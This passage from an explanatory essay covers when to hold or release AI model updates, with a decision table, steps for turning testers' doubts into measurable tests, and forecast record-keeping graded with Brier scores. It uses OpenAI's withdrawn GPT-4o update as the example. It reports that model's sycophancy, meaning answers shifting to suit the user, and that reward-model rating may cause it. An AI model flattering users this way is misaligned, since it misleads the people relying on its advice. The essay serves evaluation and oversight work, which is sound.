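| An evaluator points to a specific breach of the written goal | Hold the release until somebody fixes the problem or shows that the evaluator is wrong |
| Several evaluators separately report a similar doubt, and no test covers it | Delay for a fixed period and build a test |
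| One evaluator has an unexplained doubt, and a mistake would do lasting harm | Delay for a fixed period and build a test |
| One evaluator has an unexplained doubt, and a mistake would be easy to undo | Release to a small group and look for the suspected problem |
| The only complaint is that the solution is unfamiliar, and independent tests look good | Release it and record the doubt |

A mistake can be hard to undo even when the software is easy to restore. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice. Releasing to a small group first helps only if somebody is looking for the right problem. OpenAI tested the update on a small group, but it looked mainly at whether those users liked it.

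### Turning a doubt into a test

A delay achieves little if everyone spends it repeating tests the solution has already passed. The steps below use GPT-4o as an example, but they are suggestions, not an account of what OpenAI did.

1. Ask the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them. Have them mark particular passages and write what a better answer would have been.
2. Show other testers answers from the old and new versions side by side, without saying which is which. Ask which is worse and why.
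3. Turn the most common reason into a prediction that could prove false, such as "The new version changes its answer to suit the user more often than the old one."
4. Measure it. Ask each version the same questions twice, with the user first stating one opinion and then the opposite, and count how often the answer follows the user.
5. If the prediction fails, try the next most common reason until time runs out. Somebody with no stake in the metric then decides whether to release.

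The fourth step doesn't need many questions. If the old version followed the user on 20% of questions and the new one on 35%, about 140 questions for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People who did not write the questions should judge the answers. Lambert quotes John Schulman, who helped run the "gold" reward model experiment, as saying that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a prompt and rates the response.

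Once a test exists, the company can use it on every later version. It should still listen to its testers, because developers may start optimising for the new test as they did for the old ones.

### Keeping a record of warnings

An organisation can learn how far to trust its testers only if it records their opinions before anyone knows the result. Each entry needs:

- the version and the date;
- the tester's estimate of the chance of a serious fault, made before she sees any scores;
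- her reason, if she has one, and what would show that she was right;
- the metric's result, the final decision and who made it;
- what happened later, as judged by somebody who doesn't know what she predicted.

Testers should make an estimate for every version, including the ones they like. If they recorded only warnings, the records would show how often the warnings were right, but not how many faults the testers missed.

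The Brier score, a standard way to grade such estimates, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the estimated chance of a fault and o is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't. Lower scores are better. A tester who gives a 40% chance scores 0.36 if the version is faulty and 0.16 if it is sound. If 5% of versions are faulty, someone who always answers "5%" without looking will average about 0.048, so a tester has to score lower than that to add anything.

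Good testers may beat that figure by only a little. The testers in the earlier example, who had doubts about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones, would average about 0.044 even if they stated the odds perfectly. It would take several hundred updates to show that the difference was not luck, and GPT-4o had five major ones in about a year. But OpenAI explains that each update often combines many small adjustments that it tests separately. Testers could make an estimate for each adjustment. They could also make one for the combination, because the changes to GPT-4o looked harmless one at a time. The company could also have testers judge old versions with known faults, including the one it withdrew, provided the testers cannot recognise them.

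When a release is cancelled, no one sees how it would have performed, just as a hiring manager doesn't see how rejected applicants would have done the job. So it is worth finishing the investigation on at least some cancelled versions and telling the testers the result.
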